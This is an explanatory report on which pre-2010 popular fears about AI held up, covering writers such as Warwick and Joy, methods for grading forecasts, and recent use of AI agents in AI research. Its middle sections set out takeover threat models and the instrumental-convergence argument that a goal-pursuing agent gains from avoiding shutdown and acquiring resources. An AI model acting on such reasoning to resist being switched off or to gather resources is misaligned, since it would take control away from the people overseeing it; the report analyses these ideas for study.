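# Which popular fears about AI from before 2010 held up, and which did not

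## What people feared before 2010, and who said it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people use intelligence for, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Long before such machines did much outside the laboratory, films, newspaper columns, popular books and personal websites warned that they would improve themselves until nobody could keep up. Other warnings were that they would look down on people, fight wars for their own purposes, or end up running systems that nobody could switch off. AI systems in 2026 hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so it is now possible to check these warnings.

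In this report, a popular fear is a danger from AI that an author of any background described to a general audience before 2010, in journalism, a popular book, a film or a self-published essay. Two other groups had views on the same dangers. AI researchers built or studied AI systems for a living before 2010. Risk theorists were the few writers who argued in technical terms, before 2010, about machines smarter than people. They were chiefly the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

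### The films and the writers

Later writers often drew on James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network, Skynet, starts a nuclear war against humanity and sends humanoid robots to kill the survivors. Sequels followed in 1991, 2003 and 2009. In *The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, machines have defeated humanity and keep people as living batteries. These films are better evidence of what frightened audiences than of what anyone expected, because screenwriters don't have to believe that their plots will happen, and a story about an obedient machine would not fill a cinema.

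In September 1995, Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, told the British Association, which promotes science to the public, that machines might one day take over the planet. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and Warwick worked on robots and put electronic implants in his own body. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, reported the speech for The Independent and compared the new "life form" to the Terminator, saying it might not look like Arnold Schwarzenegger's android but could have a similar killer instinct. A writer for Salon (1999) used *The Matrix* to introduce Warwick as someone who thought the idea was more than a Hollywood invention, and as the futurist the British news media were most likely to quote.

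The day after his book *March of the Machines* came out in March 1997, Warwick (1997) made its case in *Come in humans, your time is up*, an article in a British weekly for university staff. He described a future in which people end up as farm animals and pets. Three years later the Royal Institution chose him to give its Christmas Lectures for young people. Some scientists called him a "buffoon", according to Times Higher Education, while the actress Gillian Anderson had described him as Britain's leading prophet of the robot age. Marshall, who interviewed him for the trade magazine Computing, wrote that some people saw in him the fine line between genius and lunacy.

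Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, wrote on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest and oldest AI society that Warwick's opinions were far from the majority view in AI and that he was no spokesman for the subject. Colton grouped him with the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that computers would never be intelligent, and compared both men to astrologers who borrow from astronomy. The committee's own policy was to make no predictions about the long-term future. Two AI researchers at Sussex, Blay Whitby and Inman Harvey, had also criticised Warwick's methods and claims, according to the University of Sussex's (2002) announcement of a talk by him.

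Colton's letter establishes Warwick's standing among his peers, but it is weak evidence that he was wrong, since it offers no argument about what machines could come to do. The majority it cites is the committee's impression, not a count. When 67 computer scientists were surveyed in 1972, they split roughly evenly over whether an AI "takeover" was a negligible or a substantial risk, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*.

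Charles Krauthammer was an American political newspaper columnist who had trained as a psychiatrist and followed chess closely. In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games. Krauthammer's essay on the match, the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), describes two of the games in some detail. He was less struck by the final result than by the second game, in which Deep Blue won a slow positional struggle of a kind that computers usually handled badly. He then described a future of logical creatures without human feeling. He had the least technical background of the popular authors and came closest to being an intelligent outsider reacting to a single demonstration.

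Bill Joy worked in computing but not in AI. He was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, when he wrote *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) for the technology magazine Wired. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped design three microprocessors. He described himself as more a computer architect than a scientist, and recalled that in his years of systems programming he "saw no robots here, or anywhere near". A conversation with Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in autumn 1998 changed his mind. Kurzweil was an inventor who expected people to merge with their machines. Robotics was only one of Joy's three worries, along with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of devices at the scale of molecules.

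The essay made news because of who wrote it. Markoff (2000), a technology reporter, noted that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, and that people in the computer industry were almost all more optimistic. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave Markoff the standard reply that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, because change frightens them. This is a fair warning about base rates, but it applies equally to every prediction of harm, including those that turn out right.

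The last group is self-published essays. *Transition* (Michna, 2001) began as a lecture at TransVision 2001, a Berlin conference for people interested in using technology to go beyond human biology. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, Berglas (2008) argued for banning the production of faster computer chips and gave his two small daughters as one reason. Neither essay had an editor or publisher to fix its wording on a date. Michna kept editing his page until 2016, and it cites a 2004 Economist article beside sentences that may date from the lecture. The surviving draft of Berglas's essay is the ninth, from January 2012. A striking sentence in either essay could therefore have been written after the year cited here, so exact wording is weak evidence of foresight.

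These people were lay writers only in a loose sense. Warwick held a chair in a neighbouring subject and, on a generous reading, was an AI researcher himself. Joy was a distinguished computer scientist. Like Krauthammer, they wrote for the public and from outside mainstream AI research. If Warwick or Joy got something right, we can learn little from that about the hunches of people who had never programmed a computer.

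These writers were not independent sources, either. The passage that most troubled Joy, about people drifting into dependence on machines, came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs. Joy had read it in a book by Kurzweil, where Kaczynski's name appears only on the next page. Michna quotes the same passage, along with the closing pages of Warwick's book and a long extract from Vinge. Berglas lists Joy, Good, Vinge, Omohundro and Yudkowsky in his bibliography, though he says he developed his main ideas largely independently of Vinge and Yudkowsky. When several of these texts agree, they may be repeating a single argument, and some of what they share started with the risk theorists.

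### How common the fears were

The best measure of how often the public met such ideas comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017). Fast and Horvitz searched the more than three million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all. For each paragraph, three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it sounded, and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. One concern on the list was loss of control, for which Fast and Horvitz gave Skynet as an example.

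Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the thirty years. Loss of control came up in 231 paragraphs, which is fewer than three in every hundred, or seven or eight a year in a daily newspaper. Even that figure is probably too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if at least one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed these false positives but missed about 40 percent of the real cases.

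Disproportionately few of those mentions come from before 2010. Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when disappointment with the technology led investors to pull out, and reached its lowest point in 1995, the year of Warwick's speech. It rose steeply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that raised loss of control also grew, and by the end of the period it was more than three times its 1980s level. Fast and Horvitz could not say what caused the upturn, but they pointed to the revival of neural networks, the technique behind today's systems, and to a front-page story about a 2009 meeting of AI researchers on the field's long-term future.

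The count covers only one serious American newspaper, so it leaves out films, paperbacks and the British press, where Warwick appeared regularly. It also treats harm from military robots, lost jobs and machines without ethics as separate concerns, so 231 is not the total for every fear that the popular authors raised. Fast and Horvitz tested their findings against posts on the discussion site Reddit, but only from 2010 onwards.

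Conquest by machines was a familiar way to sell a story in 1997, the year of the Deep Blue match, but writers who argued for the idea at length, as Krauthammer did, were much rarer. This fits the low count in the New York Times well enough. Newsweek billed the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Maurice Ashley, a chess grandmaster, later told Retro Report, which makes short documentaries about old news stories, that everybody presented it as the Terminator coming to take down the humans. In the online magazine Slate, Saletan (1997) ranked twenty reactions to the match by sophistication. He put the idea that computers are conquering us at the bottom, as the crudest and most common. Much of the rest of his list played down Deep Blue as a fancy calculator, a machine without emotion or a pawn of IBM's marketing department.

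Ordinary people's beliefs are harder to recover. Robert Lee's study of American attitudes, published in 1970, found that people saw the computer both as a beneficial tool and as an awesome machine that could think for itself. Perry Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* compared Lee's result with Australian answers from about a decade later and found the Australians more pessimistic. They worried that computers would take jobs and dehumanise life, and they were uneasy about the control computers could come to have over them. That unease about control is the closest any of the early surveys comes to the fears in the films.

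American polls of the 1970s were mostly about dignity and work. In a 1971 poll for Time magazine and a federation of computing societies, 54 percent agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number. Four years later, 37 percent of adults agreed with the same statement in Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). Creative Computing was a magazine for computer enthusiasts, so the fall may reflect who answered as much as any change in opinion. In both surveys, more than 90 percent of adults thought people could not escape the influence of computers.

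No poll from 1990 to 2009 appears to have asked the general public whether machines would take over. The American polls collected in Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, from 1965 and 2008, are about automation at work, and surveys on robots in the 2000s tended to ask whether people would like one at home. In 2010, Pew Research Center's *Public Sees a Future Full of Promise and Peril* reported that 81 percent of Americans expected computers to carry on conversations by 2050, but that question was about ability, not danger. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) describes a British poll that did ask about danger, in which 36 percent saw AI as a threat to the long-term survival of humanity. As late as 2019, GovAI (2019), a centre that studies how societies should govern AI, still described the study of public opinion on AI as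 relatively new.

The gap in polling makes it hard to judge whether the public's fears held up. A handful of authors published predictions that can be checked against events, but the public before 2010 left almost no record of what it expected. Even if Warwick or Joy proved right, that would not show that the average reader of The Independent or Wired was right too, because that reader may have believed all of what they wrote or none of it.

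### The ideas behind the machines

Deep Blue, the chess computer, worked the way most people in the 1990s supposed a clever machine would. Its programmers wrote the procedure themselves. For each position, the computer listed the possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, examining about 200 million positions a second. It scored the position at the end of each line, subtracting a lot for a lost queen and a little for a hemmed-in bishop, and played the move that led to the best score.

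A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is made differently. It starts as an enormous set of numbers with random values. Engineers feed it a stretch of text, have it predict the next word or piece of a word, and use the error to adjust all the numbers slightly so that the same prediction would be better next time. They repeat this over a vast quantity of writing. The resulting model can produce grammatical prose, recall facts and work through problems, though nobody wrote rules for doing so. Further training then rewards the kinds of answers the developers want. The developers choose the text and the rewards, but they have to find out what the model does as a result largely by testing it.

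Most of the fears from before 2010 are about machines that act. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, but an agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of permitted actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. The model's output specifies an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. A system that only answers questions needs a person to act on the answer before anything happens in the world, but an agent does not.

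The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to Good, who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Berglas quotes the line about the last invention in his bibliography but leaves out the proviso.

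Self-improvement is a weaker claim than an intelligence explosion. It means only that AI systems do work that makes AI systems more capable. Whether this speeds up depends on how hard each new gain is after the last one. Suppose, for example, that each step makes a system 10 percent more capable, and the first step takes a year.

- If every later step also takes a year, capability grows like money at compound interest. This is exponential growth. It becomes very large, but it never reaches infinity on any particular date.
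- If each step takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, the times add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to ten years for an unlimited number of steps. On paper, capability passes every limit within the decade.
- If each step takes longer than the one before, because the easy ideas have gone, progress slackens even though machines are doing the work.

An intelligence explosion in the strict sense happens only if each gain makes the next one easier to reach, so that the steps get shorter. Popular writers often confused this with ordinary exponential growth. Michna was an exception, and pointed out that exponential growth does not by itself lead to a mathematical singularity. Vinge had popularized the word "singularity" for the moment when machines advance beyond human understanding.

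Instrumental convergence is the argument that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. Omohundro set out a version of it in 2008, and Bostrom later named it. An agent that chooses its actions by how far they advance a goal will achieve less of almost any goal if someone switches it off, and more if it has extra money, computers or access. Staying switched on and gathering resources are therefore useful steps towards the goal, even for an agent with no survival instinct. Berglas made the same point with two harmless examples. A machine set to study the universe, or even to prolong human life, would still need to go on existing and to acquire resources. The argument assumes a system that pursues a goal steadily and can see that these steps would help. Experiments are needed to find out how far a given AI system fits that description.

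Intelligence alone would not make such a machine kind, because intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and that skill does not determine the goal. Michna called instincts and intelligence "orthogonal", or independent. A machine could have a great deal of intelligence and no drive except to obey, or a strong drive and hardly any intelligence. Bostrom later made much the same claim, which he called the orthogonality thesis. People usually have some concern for others from evolution and upbringing, but a machine has only what its makers manage to put there.

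Deep Blue again gives a small example of indifference, which is harm to people who do not count in the goal a machine pursues. Kasparov said that he lost his fighting spirit after the second game, and Krauthammer described what followed as a psychological collapse. Deep Blue's scoring included queens and bishops but not Kasparov's state of mind, so no amount of distress could have changed a move. Contempt, meaning actual hostility or disdain towards people, would require a machine whose goal gave people negative weight.

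## How to turn an old fear into a claim that can be scored

To judge whether a fear held up, we need to know what its author claimed, and popular writers seldom make their warnings checkable. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count a statement as a prediction if someone who believed it would expect a different future from someone who did not. "Machines will be a menace" hardly passes, because its author could count either a factory accident or a nuclear war as confirmation. The scorer has to find the checkable claim in the fear without exaggerating or weakening it. Armstrong and colleagues note that Schopenhauer's tips for winning arguments include stretching an opponent's claim and shrinking one's own.

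The procedure has six steps, in this order:

1. Find the oldest dated version of the text. A newspaper article keeps its wording, but the author of a web page can improve a forecast after the event, and Michna and Berglas both revised theirs. The Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages as they stood on particular days, often solves the problem.
2. Quote the claim. In a news report, separate the speaker's own words from the reporter's paraphrase, and ignore anything the speaker said years later about what they had meant.
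3. Split the claim into outcome (what happens), cause (how it comes about), motive (why the machine does it) and date (when). Many fears lack one or two of these, and a missing part gets no grade.
4. Write down what would count against each part before looking at the evidence. If nothing could, write that down too.
5. Grade each part. "Held up" means that events or experiments have borne it out, and "held up in part" that they have done so in a weaker form or only in some settings. A date has "failed" when it passes without the event, and any other part when evidence shows it to be wrong. Everything else is "not yet settled", including an outcome that is merely late.
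6. Record how surprising the claim was when its author made it. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes a five-point scale that the research firm Arb used on the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. A claim scores 1 if people generally knew it already, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend, 4 if it ran ahead of the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to go on.

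Splitting a claim into parts can change its score a great deal. Suppose a forecast has four parts, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being right. A scorer who grades the parts separately will mark about 70 percent of them correct, but one who requires the whole forecast to come true will pass only about 24 percent of such forecasts (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). A forecast can also be right about an outcome but wrong about its cause. Luu, a computer engineer who graded old predictions by well-known futurists, gave credit in such cases but admitted that a strict reader would have called those predictions false. Grading outcome and cause separately avoids having to make that choice.

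Dates should get their own grade because they are harder to predict than outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues distinguished goals that need only more work and money, whose timing people can often estimate, from goals that need a new idea. They gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of the second kind, and asked how anyone would predict the year it would be solved.

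### Warwick's forecast of 1995

Connor's report of Kevin Warwick's speech, published in The Independent on 11 September 1995, contains two forecasts with deadlines. The first is that a computer able to match "some of the thinking abilities of humans" would exist within 50 years, or by 2045. The second is that an intelligent "life form" able to out-think people could begin to take over the planet by the end of the next century, or by 2100. Connor paraphrases Warwick in both forecasts. His direct quotation from Warwick about the new form of life is more cautious: "It's possible. It would be crazy to say it can't happen."

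The article also gives a cause. Warwick argued that once machines equal people, their advantages will carry them further, and they will be able to copy themselves as living organisms do. He added that people would be left behind unless they found a way to add extra power to their own brains. The article describes the machines' motive in two ways. Connor's paraphrase gives the machine a "killer instinct", which suggests hostility. Warwick's quoted argument is that people are not generous to less intelligent animals and so cannot expect generosity from more intelligent machines. That argument fits indifference at least as well as hostility, because people can treat animals ungenerously without disliking them.

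| Part | Claim | What would count against it | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | A computer matches some human thinking abilities | No computer matches any | Held up |
| First date | By 2045 | None does so by 2045 | Held up |
| Second outcome | Machines begin to take over | Evidence that they could not | Not yet settled |
| Cause | Machines that equal people go on to surpass them, and copy themselves | Machines reach human level and stay there | Held up in part |
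| Motive | Machines treat people as people treat animals | Machines with power over people reliably treat them well | Not yet settled |
| Second date | By 2100 | No takeover has begun by the end of 2100 | Not yet settled |

The first forecast gets full marks but deserves almost no credit, because it could fail only if computers lost abilities they already had. "Some" thinking abilities could mean two, and a pocket calculator already matched people at sums. Warwick himself told the meeting that chess machines could beat some of the best players in the world. The forecast therefore scores 1 for surprise. If Warwick had said "most" instead of "some", he would have taken a real risk, and given what machines can now do, his forecast would look likely to come true, with 19 years left. But the article doesn't use the word "most", so a scorer can note the stronger reading as a reconstruction but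 shouldn't grade Warwick on it.

The cause held up partly because chess machines surpassed good human players. Whether copying held up is less clear, because programs have copied themselves since the computer viruses of the 1980s, but no machine builds another of its kind as an animal does.

The takeover forecast has a different weakness, the word "could". If people are still in charge in 2100, a defender can reply that Warwick only called a takeover possible. Armstrong and colleagues found the same problem in Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives of AI systems and split its thesis into two versions. They judged the weak version, that such drives could emerge, nearly certain, but found that the strong version, that they very likely would, needed further assumptions. If we split Warwick's forecast the same way, no event could refute the weak claim that machines could take over. The strong claim,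 that they will begin to do so by 2100, could come true at any time but can't fail before then. It rates about 3 for surprise, because Good had made the core of the argument thirty years earlier and around half of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey already saw a substantial risk of takeover.

### Where scorers go wrong

The easiest way to make a forecaster look accurate is to count only the correct predictions. Karnofsky noticed that Heinlein predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it. An admirer could quote whichever turned out right. Luu points out that a futurist who is right 4 percent of the time will have 20 successes to show after 500 predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Ray Kurzweil with an accuracy of 86 percent, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu recovered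 the list as it stood at the time, graded it, and found an accuracy of 7 percent.

The remedy is to choose the authors and texts first, then grade every prediction in them. Karnofsky chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because of anything they had predicted. Arb then collected 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and pulled out every prediction it could find. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 percent of the time, although Karnofsky thought many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. This work is slow. *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a January 2025 post, describes an attempt to automate most of it with language models.

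Even a careful scorer of popular fears can't fully avoid survivorship bias. People still read Joy and Warwick partly because AI became important, while columnists whose worse forecasts were forgotten don't get scored. Judging by the writers who are still read therefore probably makes popular writers as a group look more accurate than they were.

Readers can interpret vague words to fit later events. The designer Buckminster Fuller forecast a realistic accounting system for wealth, based on energy. Because computers use energy to create Bitcoin, admirers say that Fuller predicted it, though Luu found that Bitcoin is very different from the system Fuller described. Vague wording can also hurt a forecaster. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Arb marked this as incorrect, and a reader of Karnofsky's essay objected. A person orbited the Earth in 1961,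 so the verdict depends on whether "space travel" means a few astronauts or ordinary passengers. The word "predict" is ambiguous too. AI Impacts notes that one person may use it for the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, and another for the year when it seems almost certain.

Armstrong and colleagues broke Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. They sensibly required a prediction to have been useful to somebody planning for the future in 1999, not just impressive in hindsight. The volunteers judged 42 percent true or weakly true and could not classify 11 percent. Kurzweil himself had counted 102 of 108 correct in one review and 127 of 147 in another. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the online account of this exercise, noted that whether a vague prediction passes depends on how charitable the reader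 is. Using several graders at least shows where they disagree.

Repeated claims can look like independent agreement, so the scorer should trace each claim to its earliest source, count it once, and count a later version only for what it adds, such as a date or a different cause. *The Terminator* and its three sequels before 2010 share a single idea, and a newspaper that compares a professor's speech to the film adds no evidence for it. Kaczynski's passage on dependence reached readers through Kurzweil, Joy and Michna, but it is still one forecast. Arb avoided part of the problem by leaving out fiction. Armstrong and colleagues were less strict, holding that a story is not itself a prediction but that its characters' reactions can imply one, for instance that people will perceive feelings in machines.

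Warwick's forecast of a machine takeover runs to 2100, so it is 74 years too early to call it a failure. The years without a takeover can still lower its probability. Suppose he had put the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 20 percent, spread evenly over 105 years. After 31 years without one, the chance for the remaining years would fall to about 15 percent. If he expected the danger mainly after 2045, as the order of his forecasts implies, it would stay close to 20 percent. A forecast graded "not yet settled" should therefore come with a note on what the forecaster would have expected to see by now.

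A warning can look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. In the late 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. Two critics later ranked this among the greatest unfounded health scares. But Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that American regulators cut the permitted nitrite and required an additive that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable amount of the chemicals. The absence of harm after that is little evidence about how dangerous the nitrites originally were.

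People can also excuse a failed prediction by saying that the warning prevented the harm, so the scorer needs evidence that somebody acted on the warning and that the action could have prevented the harm. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey and killed one of them, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. The programme reached only 40 million of 200 million people, but no epidemic came. Vaccinating a fifth of the country is unlikely to explain why the rest escaped, and Hansen and Tickner count the warning as a real false alarm.

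The millennium bug is harder to classify. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, and programmers spent years repairing them. A commentary for Project Syndicate grouped the bug with failed prophecies of doom and complained that no software engineer had confessed that the scare was a con. The repairs show that the fault was real, but finding out whether they prevented a disaster would require comparing organisations that made them with similar ones that did not.

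### Judging by what people knew at the time

Rating how surprising a claim was requires setting aside what happened next, which people do badly. Armstrong and colleagues cite research showing that people see past events as inevitable and misremember their own forecasts as correct. They suggest reconstructing what a sensible reader would have thought at the time, and two of their case studies show how misleading that can be.

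The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The group behind it included some of the best computing experts alive and had broken the problem down sensibly, and nobody in 1955 had solid grounds for calling the tasks unfeasible. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no experience of AI, compared the field to alchemy and said that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and with context. A careful reader would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus and would have been wrong for decades.

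Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that none of the Dartmouth tasks had been completed. Machines now use language fluently, so that predicted outcome has held up, but it came more than half a century late. Dreyfus was right about the difficulties, but he also concluded that no direct work towards intelligent machines was possible at the time and that in the long run such machines would be non-digital. Today's systems run on digital computers. He later said that he had never called AI's achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues rightly grade his 1965 text rather than this later account.

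An author's reputation also distorts judgment. Armstrong and colleagues recommend hiding the name, or imagining that the same words came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, as the press called Kaczynski. Joy read the passage on dependence without the name by accident, before he knew that Kaczynski had written it.

### Which forecasts are available to score

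Which forecasts we can grade depends on which were published and which dates have passed. Suppose that in 1990 equal numbers of people expected human-level AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2005 only the ten-year forecasts could have failed, so somebody who studied the failures might conclude that people always think AI is a decade away. AI Impacts, which collects evidence about AI forecasts, uses a similar example in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* to criticize an earlier paper by Armstrong and Sotala. They had found that failed predictions had much the same spread as all predictions, and inferred that recent ones were probably flawed in the same way. AI Impacts replied that failed predictions over-represent short ones, so the resemblance does not support the inference. The same bias affects popular fears, since those with early dates may already have failed,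 but Warwick's, which he set for 2100, cannot have failed yet.

Published predictions also tend to favor early dates, because people who expect something soon have more reason to write about it and editors have more reason to print them. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that before 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* reports that an early version of a widely used collection of AI predictions included Kurzweil's prediction but left out Kapor's opposing one. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated that such biases together shift the median predicted date by less than a decade. The gap may be wider for fears about AI, because few people write essays to say that machines will not take over. A fair comparison requires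 finding and grading those denials too.

AI researchers are not a neutral standard either, since people who expect early success are more likely to choose AI as a career. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median researcher working specifically on human-level AI expected it about two decades sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in the field. AI Impacts could not rule out that better knowledge produced this gap.

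### Past technology panics as a comparison

Sceptics often argue that people have feared every new technology and have always been wrong. The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023) gives examples from music, including fears that record albums would make live shows redundant, that radio would destroy the record industry and that digital editing would undermine musicians' artistry. Examples chosen because the fears didn't come true can't show how often such fears are wrong. Counting only the fears that did come true has the same problem.

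According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources* of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, Mazur examined 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. He could not pick cases to suit a conclusion, because another researcher had compiled the list by 1977, when the truth about many of them was still unclear. Mazur found 18 valid warnings and 13 false alarms. With so few cases, the underlying share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. Heavily promoted warnings were neither more nor less likely to be true than the others, so the publicity around the Terminator comparison is not evidence for or against Warwick.

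Hansen and Tickner started instead with 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They agreed that only four were false alarms: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence for another third was still uncertain.

Hansen and Tickner counted a fear as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk did not exist, so their figure of four out of 88 is not the share of fears that prove false. They left out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no regulator had restricted the vaccine, but anyone scoring popular fears would mark that claim as failed because large studies contradicted it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study had labelled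 highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. If Cox is right, the true number of false alarms is higher even by the study's own definition.

Mazur's figure is the more useful of the two, but it concerns existing chemicals and treatments that scientists could test. Fears about machines that nobody had built are a different kind of guess, including the fear of grey goo, in which tiny self-copying devices consume everything. The size of the feared harm matters too. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out that people have developed many technologies and that none has caused a catastrophe on the scale the essay considers. That record slightly understates the risk, because nobody would have survived to record a technology that killed everyone. Even so, a scorer who knew nothing else might start near even odds for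 a claim that a new technology will do some real damage, and far lower for a claim that it will end human control of the planet.

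## Scoring the fear that machines would improve themselves

In *Terminator 2* (1991), a robot from the future explains how the war began. Skynet went online on 4 August 1997, began to learn "at a geometric rate" and became self-aware 25 days later. This is the best-known version of the fear, but the speech mentions only learning, not Skynet redesigning itself. Geometric growth is the same as exponential growth, so the line does not describe an intelligence explosion.

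Stephen Hawking's 1990s lecture *Life in the Universe* comes closer. Michna quotes its passage about "a race of self-designing beings" who improve themselves at an ever-increasing rate, but these beings are humans who have altered their own genes. Hawking discusses machines later, as a practical way to travel between stars, and adds that this mechanical life "could also be self-designing". He expected self-improvement to speed up, but the passage is weak evidence that he was predicting this of computers.

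Berglas described the fear in full. He argued that a machine about as intelligent as a person must be able to understand a copy of itself and improve it. The copy would be slightly smarter and so better at making the next one, and the process would run like a nuclear chain reaction. He thought this set AI apart from other technology, since aeroplanes do not design new aeroplanes. The machine could go from barely intelligent to "hyper intelligent" in a very short time, though he did not say how short. Michna's long extract from Vinge includes the phrase "a matter of hours", but Vinge uses it to describe a scenario by the science fiction writer Greg Bear.

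The popular fear combines three claims: machines will help to build better machines, one machine will rewrite itself alone, and the process will outrun people within hours or days. The last two claims get two grades each, because each contains two ideas and one could be true without the other. A machine wouldn't need a motive of its own to improve itself, because it could be following instructions.

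| Claim | What would count against it | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do work that makes machines more capable | People still do all the research | Held up |
| A machine improves by rewriting its own program | Machines improve by another route | Failed |
| It needs no people | Machines match people at research and still cannot do without them | Not yet settled |
| It outruns people within hours or days of starting | Months pass and people still run the work | Failed |
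| Each gain makes the next one easier to reach | New gains get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them | Not yet settled |

### Machines that do AI research

*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the company's own work changed. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand, as at any other technology company. Then they began copying short pieces of code from chatbots into their text editors, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model "instrumental in creating itself". According to Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*, this meant OpenAI had used the model to debug its training runs, manage its deployment and diagnose failures in its tests.

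OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often such help succeeds. OpenAI estimated how long the research tasks its staff gave to coding agents would have taken a person, and what share of them the agents finished without human help. For tasks of two to four hours, that share rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

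OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to coding agents, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* reported. This could bias the trend in success rates in either direction. If researchers learn what agents do well and hand over more of it, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. But they may also come to trust agents with harder problems, which would hide a real improvement.

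A better question is whether AI companies now progress faster than they did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside audit. METR, which tests AI models, takes no payment from Anthropic for this work. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

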